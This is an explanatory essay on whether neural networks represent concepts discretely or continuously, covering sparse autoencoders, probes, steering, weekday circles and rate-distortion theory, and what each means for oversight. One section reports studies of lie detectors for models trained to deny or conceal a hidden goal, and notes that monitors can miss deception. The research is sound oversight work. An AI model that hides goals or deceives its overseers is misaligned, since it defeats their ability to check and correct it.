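# Discrete and continuous concept representations in neural networks, and what each means for oversight

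## Activations, features and the three tasks of oversight

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples and compute with long lists of numbers. People mostly think and speak in separate concepts, such as a colour, a date or a refusal. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have not settled whether a network's numbers contain anything like separate concepts. In the simplest sense, a representation is discrete if it takes one of a finite list of values, as a word does, and continuous if it can take any value along a range, as a temperature does. The question matters in practice because interpretability is one means of oversight, the work people do to check what an AI system is doing and why, and to correct it.

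### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses test sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which naturally continues with "Bob". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M.

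The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the final "to" can come to reflect that Alice is the giver. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position on its own. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received:

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁)

and so on up the stack. This running vector is the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a paper from the developer of the Claude models, is the origin of this way of describing a transformer. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer can leave something there for a later layer to pick up. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced one such channel: some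 layers write to a small part of the stream, later layers read from it, and the effect is to suppress particular items in the context. A model that is to answer "Bob" has to rule out "Alice" in some such way.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Text enters and leaves the model as discrete tokens, but everything in between is continuous, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and nothing in the architecture forces the vectors to fall into separate groups.

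### Why a concept need not have its own neuron

A feature is the part of an activation that carries one concept, whatever its geometric form. The simplest arrangement would give each concept one neuron, that is, one number in a layer. Some neurons behave this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a neuron that responds to a mix of cats and cars. On the rival view, many neurons together store each concept, and each neuron helps store many concepts. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) traces this view to work from 1987 on parallel distributed processing.

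There is even less reason to treat a single number in the residual stream as the unit that represents a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform all the vectors with an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that read them. Every number would change, but the model would behave the same. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are fixed lines through activation space along which many numbers change together.

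A network can also use directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

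Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even when the neighbour is absent. A threshold can remove an error of that size. But if the features on both sides of an absent one are present together, the false reading doubles to about 0.62, and a threshold high enough to remove that would also remove weak genuine signals. Superposition is therefore useful only when few features are present at a time. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a high-dimensional space has room for very many features. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks and left open how much of this geometry carries over to real ones.

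The linear representation hypothesis extends the picture to full-sized models. It holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, with most strengths at zero. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where x is the activation, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in the text at hand. The sum is sparse if at most k of the m strengths differ from zero, with k much smaller than m. Garg and colleagues separate this claim from a second one that people often run together with it: that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to recover each zᵢ to within a small error. The second claim demands more of the network. If the reader may use any decoding method, the number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to k. If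 the reader may use only weighted sums, it grows roughly as k². Either way it grows only with the logarithm of m, so a model could store an enormous stock of features provided that few are in play at once.

The hypothesis is already partly discrete and partly continuous, because the features in an activation come from a finite list but the strength of each can take any value in a range. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives one reason to take the list seriously. It assumes that strengths are never negative, and proves that if features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some activations. The proof assumes the hypothesis, so it cannot show that real models satisfy it.

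### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a concept from activations. Researchers collect texts in which the concept is present and others in which it is absent, record the model's activations, and fit the weights w and b in

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the residual stream at one layer and one token, this is a linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as the best-studied kind.

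A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about the concept. The model may still make no use of that information. Steering addresses this by changing the activation during a run and observing the output. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used a blend instead on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program:

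x′ = (1 − α)x + αβ(‖x‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here v is the concept's direction, the double bars denote a vector's length, α sets how much of the original activation the concept replaces, and β scales the added concept vector. Amplifying a concept this way could increase the number of puzzles AlphaZero solved on that theme. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have probed and steered truthfulness, sentiment and refusal as directions in the residual stream of language models.

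Probes and steering usually start with a concept that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained,

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The rows of the matrix M are the dictionary directions f₁ to fₙ, the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the numbers c₁ to cₙ are strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

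‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

so the SAE pays for errors in rebuilding and also for every bit of strength it uses, which drives most strengths to zero.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (2, 0.6, 0.9), and the dictionary has four directions: f₁ = (1, 0, 0) for plural nouns, f₂ = (0, 1, 0) for negation, f₃ = (0, 0, 1) for money and f₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) for legal language. Multiplying x by M gives (2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.08). With b = (0, −0.7, −1, −0.08), ReLU leaves c = (2, 0, 0, 1), which means "plural noun at strength 2, legal language at strength 1". The rebuilt activation is 2f₁ + f₄ = (2, 0.6, 0.8), which differs from x by 0.1 in the last number. The first three directions could have rebuilt x exactly, but at a total strength of 3.5 instead of 3. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 for the two-direction description and 0.35 for the exact one, so training favours the two-direction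 description.

A real SAE produces numbered directions without names. People or another language model name them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each direction is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the training objective rewards only sparsity and accurate rebuilding of the activations. The resulting directions may therefore not match the model's own features.

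### Reading, verifying and communicating

Three tasks of oversight depend on access to a model's concepts: reading them, verifying claims about them, and communicating them to people.

Reading means finding out which concepts a model is representing at a given moment. An overseer might want to know whether the model is representing deception in the answer it has just given. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI describe a case in which the text alone cannot show whether a model is lying. Two specially trained models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is telling the truth. Once the researchers had removed the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations scored the lie above the honest denial in about 99.5% of pairings. The probe was a small transformer that took in many layers and tokens, and its target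 was statements that the model believes to be false, which is narrower than deception in general. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from a few months earlier, reports much less success. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal a behaviour, activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The FAR.AI case is therefore an example of successful reading, but it doesn't show how often reading will succeed.

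Verifying means testing whether a feature stands for the concept in its label and whether the model uses it. Cunningham and colleagues trained an SAE in which one direction seemed to stand for the apostrophe. To check the meaning, they counted the tokens on which the feature was active and found mostly apostrophes, especially when the activation was strong. The label was too broad, since other features covered the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". To check whether the model used the feature, they removed it from the residual stream during a run, and the logit for "s" fell the most. That letter follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives.

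A feature can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Räz gives the example of a network that seems to have learned "airplane" in order to recognise hangars, when it may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. That feature would affect the output but have the wrong name. A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it is named for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies this long-standing point to lie detection.

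Communicating means teaching a person a concept well enough that they can apply it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The researchers extracted directions from AlphaZero, kept those that its own games expressed better than human games did, and found positions that exemplified each one. The grandmasters received no names or definitions for the concepts. They tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were so few players.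 They also acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from a general readiness to look for counterintuitive moves.

The form of a concept could matter for each task. Reading would be easiest if one direction were active whenever a model deceived. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats the existence of such a feature as an open question. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model, so a probe fitted to one might miss cases that show up along another. In verification, a codebook (a finite list of vectors from which a network must choose) would let a tester review every use of a given entry. A concept that lies along a curve in activation space, called a representation manifold, might instead be scattered over many SAE features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture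 Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering with just one of those features pushes the activation off the curve, which would make the result a poor test of the concept. In communication, a single word may be enough for a discrete concept, but most positions on a continuous scale have no word of their own, so a person may need a number or several examples to grasp one.

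## Four questions about whether a concept is discrete or continuous

Researchers who call a representation discrete may mean that the concept has only a few possible values, that the model's activations bunch together, or that the output stays the same across a whole region of activation space. They may also mean only that they have described the representation with a list of symbols. A concept can be discrete in one of these senses and continuous in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

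- Values: which values can the concept take? There may be one (the concept is simply present or absent), a finite set, or a continuous range such as an interval or a circle.
- Occupancy: when the model reads ordinary text, do its activations form separate clusters, or do they also fill the space between?
- Response: if someone moves the activation little by little, does the output change smoothly or in jumps?
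- Description: does the observer record the result in finite symbols or in real numbers?

The question of values is about the concept itself, independent of any network. Occupancy and response are facts about a particular network at a particular layer, and description is the observer's choice.

### Concepts as sets with distances

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make the question of values precise in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature, by which they mean the concept itself, as a metric space, which is a set Z with a distance d between any two members. If Z has a single member, such as "Eiffel Tower", the concept is atomic, and a text either contains it or doesn't. If Z is a finite set with distances measured along the branches of a tree, as one might do for dog breeds, the concept is hierarchical. If Z is an interval, a circle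 or a region with more dimensions, the concept is continuous.

The distance carries information that a bare list lacks. For the days of the week, numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, a natural choice is the number of days between them by the shorter way round:

d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

Monday is then one day from Sunday and three from Thursday. Human errors follow the same pattern. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that when people get the current day wrong, they most often name a neighbouring one.

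The researcher has to choose both Z and d. Modell and colleagues treat dates as points on a continuous circle 365 units long, even though their inputs were separate names such as "1st January". One could similarly treat a weekday as one of seven names or as a stretch of a continuous week. They acknowledge that even a reasonable first guess is hard to find for emotions.

The multidimensional linear representation hypothesis connects these sets to activations:

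Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x), summed over the concepts f present in x

Here x is the input and Ψ(x) is the activation. The nonnegative number ρ_f(x) measures how strongly concept f is present. The unit vector v_f(x) represents the concept's value and lies in V_f, the concept's subspace of activation space, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace. The ordinary linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which V_f is a line and v_f never changes, so only the strength can vary.

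Suppose a model uses a plane for weekdays and a third, perpendicular axis for the past tense. Monday lies at 0 degrees in the plane, and each later day lies 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round. For "She left on Tuesday", with the weekday at strength 3 and the past tense at strength 0.5, the activation is

3 × (0.623, 0.782, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.87, 2.35, 0.5)

The first two numbers form a vector whose angle identifies Tuesday and whose length is the strength, 3, while the past tense has only a strength.

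Modell and colleagues then propose the continuous correspondence hypothesis, which holds that a continuous, one-to-one map φ_f takes each value z in Z to a direction, v_f = φ_f(z). This means that a small change in the value makes a small change in the direction, and no two values share a direction. If Z is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the set of directions has the same topology as Z. An interval becomes an unbroken curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. Modell and colleagues found shapes broadly consistent with this for colours, dates and years.

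A finite set easily satisfies the hypothesis, because every map from a finite set of separate points is continuous. The weekdays need only seven different directions, which can be in a jumbled order. Order depends on distance, and Modell and colleagues address it with an additional hypothesis that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two directions falls as the distance between the values grows. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, likewise argues that the interesting finding about weekdays is their order, which a theory of sparse sums of directions doesn't address.

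The continuous correspondence hypothesis also rules out a simple continuous case. If a network stored temperature as the length of a vector along one fixed line, the value would vary while the direction stayed the same, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) avoids this problem with a looser definition. It defines a concept as a topological space, a set with a notion of nearness but no measured distance, and counts any one-to-one map into activation space as representing it.

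### Seven weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-studied test case in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They took SAEs trained on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle.

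Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 of the problems, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can solve them.

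As for occupancy, Engels and colleagues found the activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. They then wrote phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times on the circle. Chris Olah proposes a similar test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in which finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

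*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. The activations moved in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also tested whether the model uses the shift, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it the same distance along a late–early direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama therefore seems to represent the time of day outside the weekday circle, which weakens the continuous reading of the "very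 early" result.

Ordinary text is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. In the circle's plane, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the clusters overlapped. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the circle. This is good evidence that context doesn't create in-between weekdays. But an overseer watching a running model sees only the original activation, and would have to run six altered copies of the text to do the same subtraction.

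How the output responds to steering depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along a curve fitted through the weekdays at layer 28 of the same model, close to the output, and saw probability pass smoothly from one day to the next. When Gupta and colleagues did this at layer 2, the output changed in steps. Goodfire's *manifold steering* describes the model's unsteered output probabilities for such questions as forming seven clusters in a rough circle, so even the smooth path passes through unusual output probabilities between the clusters.

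All of this concerns a concept that already has seven names, the kind we would most expect to form clusters. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuously varying concepts to future work.

### Graded confidence, strength and vague words

A yes-or-no fact has two values, but a model may be more or less sure of it. Gupta and colleagues tested something close to this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording changed, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it as it should have if uncertainty were a position between the two days. At an even split, the average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day, while the angle stayed about as close to a single day as before. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along the line from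 the centre to that day. The choice of day was therefore discrete, and the distance from the centre was graded. "Usually" and "sometimes" describe how often something happens, which differs from doubt about a single flight, but the researchers also tried percentages and either/or wording.

An on-or-off feature can also have a graded length. A feature for Arabic text would be a ray that starts at zero and runs in one fixed direction. Olah requires every linear feature to scale this way, including one with many values. If those values lie on a circle, scaling any point on it up or down should change the concept's intensity but not its meaning.

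Strength may mean different things for different features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text, and treats strength as the model's confidence in its count. For other features, strength might reflect how prominent the concept is in the text. A weak reading on a "deception" feature could then mean low confidence that the text contains a serious lie, or high confidence that it contains a trivial one.

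Even the question of values is hard to answer when a concept is vague. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, the number of grains is always a whole number, and the word "heap" either applies or doesn't, but nobody can point to the grain whose removal ends the heap. We could give the concept two values with a disputed boundary, or a continuous degree between 0 and 1. A network trained on human text might represent it with a sharp threshold, a gradual scale, or both at different layers.

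Anthropic researchers asked several versions of Claude to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a "potentially fuzzy concept" was to a passage. The versions mostly agreed, but Claude 3 Haiku gave more all-or-nothing ratings than the others. All the versions rated the same passages, so the difference came from how each one described them. Ratings are outputs, so they cannot show whether the underlying activations were equally all-or-nothing.

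Human observers can also use either description. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count both as a family of ten discrete features and as a position on a continuous curve. An automatic search found the features, but they split one quantity into many pieces. The curve is simpler, but the researchers had to know which quantity they were looking for before they could fit it.

### The objection from 16-bit numbers

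Computers commonly store each number in an activation with 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 different values. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, so at this precision it would have at most 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Because that number is finite, one might object that every representation in a computer is discrete and the question has a trivial answer.

The premise is true, but it applies equally to every concept in every such model, so it can't be used to distinguish a refusal from a temperature. It is more useful to compare the gaps between clusters with the size of the rounding steps. In the standard half-precision format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 differ by 1/1,024. The gaps between weekdays are 0.90 of the circle's radius, hundreds of times larger than the rounding steps at that relative precision. Running the model with 32-bit numbers is also a direct test,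 because any clusters caused by rounding should then disappear.

The objection does show that a claim of continuity is too loose unless it specifies a scale. Every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous, and researchers observe only a finite number of texts. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the parts of a fitted curve between observed activations come from interpolation. A claim of continuity should therefore state the smallest difference in the concept that produces distinguishable activations, or how much the output changes for a step of a given size.

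### The atomic view and Smith's case against it

Much of the work on SAEs has assumed the same answer about values for every concept: it is present or absent, with some strength. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, takes this view apart. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. The argument under attack has three premises:

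1. Networks represent some or many of their features as directions (the weak linear representation hypothesis).
2. Networks represent all, or nearly all, of their features this way (the strong hypothesis).
3. Each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation (the monosemanticity assumption).

If all of this is true, a large enough catalogue of directions describes a model completely, and an overseer could check that every entry is safe.

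Smith accepts that many features are directions, because researchers have found so many examples. But these examples don't show that nearly all features are directions, especially since the main tool for finding features, the SAE, can return only directions.

Smith argues against the strong hypothesis using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system can act in accordance with a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program probably needs an internal record of the board, but it may have no feature for the rule about how knights move. When AlphaZero ranks one move above another after a search hundreds of moves deep, the reasons for the ranking may not be stored in any one place. This example is weaker evidence about activations than it appears, because the search is a separate procedure that calls the network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal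 tree search inside a language model, and offers the example only to show that tacit computation is possible.

Tacit representation also undermines an argument for ever larger catalogues of features. Anthropic trained an SAE with 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about individual street intersections and small coffee shops. Olah inferred from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. That follows only if a model needs a separate feature for each thing it can answer questions about.

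Smith has several objections to monosemanticity. One is that it is unclear which concepts are simple enough to have their own direction, since "dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds. A larger dictionary doesn't settle this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six directions are enough, but a large SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. Some variables may also have a clear function but no meaning outside it, like a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Such a feature would be hard to name from only the texts on which it was active.

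In a later review of the post, Smith regrets not having called the strong hypothesis wrong outright, and adds a regress objection. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must explain how the feature understands it. This is a reason not to treat a labelled feature as an explanation of understanding. It doesn't settle whether activations break down into directions, a narrower claim that Smith considers more defensible, though still doubtful.

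A catalogue of directions may be a good way for overseers to find an example of worrying behaviour, but it cannot rule such behaviour out, because a model might pursue a goal that no entry represents.

Smith also cites Engels and colleagues as evidence that not all features are one-dimensional. Olah replies that a circle is not one-dimensional but can still be linear in the sense that matters most for current methods, because a model can add it to other features and scale it up or down. The seven spokes that Gupta and colleagues found could even be read as partly atomic, with one ray for each day, but those rays would be far from perpendicular. On a regular heptagon, Tuesday at strength 1 gives a reading of cos 51.4°, or about 0.62, along Monday's direction, which is twice the interference between neighbours in the toy network's pentagon. A catalogue of seven separate entries would also leave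 out the order of the days, which is the part of the geometry that matters for working out what day comes two days after Monday.

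## What rate-distortion theory says about codes with few bits

One argument for discrete concepts is that a network with little room for each concept should round each one off to a few values, much as people say "warm" instead of "23.4 degrees". We can check this argument with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. "Discrete" here refers to how values are described, so the question is whether the best code, when bits are scarce, rebuilds every value as one of a few separate points or can rebuild values anywhere along the range.

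### Bits against error

A source produces a value X, an encoder turns it into a signal, and a decoder turns the signal into a rebuilt value X̂. The mutual information between X and X̂ is

I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find its value. H(X | X̂) is the average number still needed if you already know X̂. No finite number of questions can determine a real number exactly, but the mutual information can be finite because X̂ only narrows X down.

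The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information that allows an average error of at most D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

The function d scores how bad it is to rebuild x as x̂. For numbers, d is usually the squared difference, (x − x̂)². *A Block Hierarchy for Rate-Distortion and Dispersion of Binary Markov Sources* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the minimisation as keeping as little information about X as the error limit allows. *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* (Martínez, 2024) works through the simple example of a fair coin. Reporting every toss correctly takes 1 bit per toss. Sending nothing and always guessing heads takes 0 bits and is wrong half the time. Half a bit per toss can reduce the error rate to 11%.

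No code can send half a bit about a single toss. R(D) is a limit that codes approach by describing long sequences of values together. Cover and Thomas explain in their textbook that, at the same rate, this gives a lower error than describing the values one at a time.

If X follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ², and d is squared error, then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D ≤ σ²

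so every extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. With σ² = 1, the error is 0.25 at 1 bit and 0.0625 at 2 bits. The optimal X̂ is also Gaussian, with variance σ² − D, so it can take any value at all.

A code that uses 1 bit per number can draw its rebuilt values from a continuum, but only if it encodes many numbers together. A 1-bit code that handles one number at a time has only two rebuilt values. Ideally these are about −0.80 and 0.80, which gives an error of 0.36. A 1-bit code for sequences of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible rebuilt sequences, so each number can take a vast range of values. In *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources*, Mao, Gray and Linder (2010) built a 1-bit code for long sequences with 2²⁸ possible levels for each number, which reduced the error to 0.2542.

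### When the best code uses separate points

The Gaussian turns out to be a special case. For squared error, Shannon's lower bound is

R(D) ≥ h(X) − ½ log₂(2πeD)

where h(X), the differential entropy, measures how widely the values of X spread. The Gaussian meets this bound exactly. Koch (2015), in *The Shannon Lower Bound is Asymptotically Tight*, notes that only some special sources do, although for many others R(D) approaches the bound as the allowed error shrinks to zero.

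Researchers had found exact solutions only for cases that meet Shannon's bound. According to *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998), this led them to assume that the optimal X̂ is always continuous. Fix had reached a different answer in 1978, in a paper that few people noticed, and Rose reached it independently in 1994. For a single number and squared error, the optimal X̂ is discrete if the source doesn't meet Shannon's bound. If the source also has a bounded range, X̂ takes finitely many values.

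The reason has to do with smoothness. *On Grünbaum's problem for symmetric configurations* (2026) restates Fix's result for a source with finitely many values x, which occur with probabilities P(x), using the function

C(y) = Σ α(x) P(x) e^(−s(x − y)²)

The number s sets how heavily error counts, and the α(x) are positive weights. C(y) measures roughly how much the code would improve if it used the point y a little more often. At the optimum, C never rises above 1, and the code uses only points where C equals 1. Because C is a sum of bell curves, it is so smooth that if it equalled 1 along a short stretch, it would equal 1 everywhere. But C falls towards zero far from the source's values, so it can equal 1 only at separate points. The same reasoning applies to a source that fills a bounded interval, with an integral in place of the sum.

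Take a source that produces every number between 0 and 1 equally often. A simple 2-bit code cuts the interval into four equal cells and rebuilds each number as the midpoint of its cell: 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. The average squared error in a cell of width w is w²/12, which gives 1/192, or about 0.0052. For this source h(X) = 0, so Shannon's bound at that error is

½ log₂(192 / 2πe) ≈ 1.75 bits

*Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) gives an upper bound as well as the lower one. No source needs more bits than a Gaussian with the same variance. The variance here is 1/12, so the upper bound is ½ log₂(16), or 2 bits. The gap of a quarter of a bit between the two bounds measures how far the uniform distribution is from a Gaussian.

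No exact formula for the true optimum exists, but Mao and colleagues computed it numerically:

| Rate | Points in the optimal reproduction | Lowest possible error | Error with equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 3 | 0.0173 | 0.0208 |
| 2 bits | 6 | 0.00396 | 0.00521 |
| 3 bits | 12 | 0.00095 | 0.00130 |

At 1 bit, the three points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the code uses them with probabilities 0.368, 0.264 and 0.368. One bit isn't enough to specify one of three points, so the optimal assignment is partly random. A value of 0.35, halfway between two points, is assigned to 0.2 about 60% of the time and to 0.5 about 40% of the time, so the categories overlap. The points also don't correspond to anything in the source, where 0.2 is no more common than 0.3. The best description of a continuous quantity can therefore be a discrete code, and an overseer who found three such points in a network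 would be wrong to conclude that the quantity has three natural kinds.

Engineers found a similar result when they studied which inputs send the most information through a noisy channel. In the binomial channel, the sender chooses the bias of a coin and the receiver sees how many heads come up in n tosses. The sender could use any bias from 0 to 1, but *The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best strategy uses only finitely many. With one toss, these are just 0 and 1. As n increases, their number grows at least as fast as √(n log log n), up to a constant, so a more informative channel supports more distinct signals. *On Properties of the Support of Capacity-Achieving Distributions* (Fahs and Abou-Faycal, 2016) describes discrete inputs as the usual outcome across many kinds of noise. The best-known exception is again Gaussian. With Gaussian noise and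 a limit on average power, the best input is continuous.

### How one point splits into two

Rose's method finds the optimal points by gradually raising the penalty on error. It minimises

I(X; X̂) + β × (average squared error)

with I measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When β is small, information costs more than it is worth, and the best code rebuilds everything as the average. For the uniform source, that is a single point at 0.5 and a rate of zero.

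To see when a second point becomes worthwhile, put two points at 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, where ε is tiny, and let the code use them equally often. Rose's algorithm then repeats two steps. It first assigns each value x to the points, with the nearer one more likely. The probability of the upper point is

1 / (1 + e^(−4βε(x − 0.5))) ≈ ½ + βε(x − 0.5)

It then moves each point to the average of the values assigned to it. For the upper point, this average is 2βε × variance above 0.5. Each round therefore multiplies the offset by 2β × variance, which is β/6 for a variance of 1/12, so the points split once β passes 6. If β is 5, an offset of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0083 and the points merge again. If β is 7, it grows to 0.0117 and they move apart.

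Rose proves that, in any number of dimensions, a cluster splits when 1/β falls to twice its variance along its longest axis. The new points separate along that axis. New points can also appear with zero probability, which then gradually increases. In both cases, the number of points jumps as β rises steadily, but the code changes gradually because the new points start out either almost on top of each other or with almost no probability.

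### Atoms, prototypes and exemplars

Researchers have used the same trade-off to explain how languages name colours, and Martínez applies it to an old dispute about human concepts. Atomists hold that a concept is a symbol without internal structure. Their opponents hold that it is a body of information, either a prototype (a summary of the typical bird, for example) or a set of exemplars (particular birds that a person remembers). Martínez argues that efficient coding produces symbol-like, prototype-like and exemplar-like behaviour.

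The main example is a toy world of 4,000 objects, each with two measurements, such as length and weight. The objects form four round Gaussian clumps of equal size. With 2 bits, the optimal code has four signals. The encoder sends the signal for the nearest clump, and the decoder rebuilds the object as the clump's centre. The signals work as atoms and the centres as prototypes, so the two theories describe different parts of one process. The squared error drops from about 30.6 with no signal to about 1.93. A code with 40 signals does no better when the encoder chooses among them partly at random to keep the rate at 2 bits.

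Above 2 bits, the only remaining error is the scatter inside each clump, which is Gaussian and equally wide in every direction, so there is no longest axis along which to split. The optimal reproduction then becomes continuous, a change Rose calls an "explosion". The best description of the same four clumps is therefore discrete at a low rate and continuous at a higher one.

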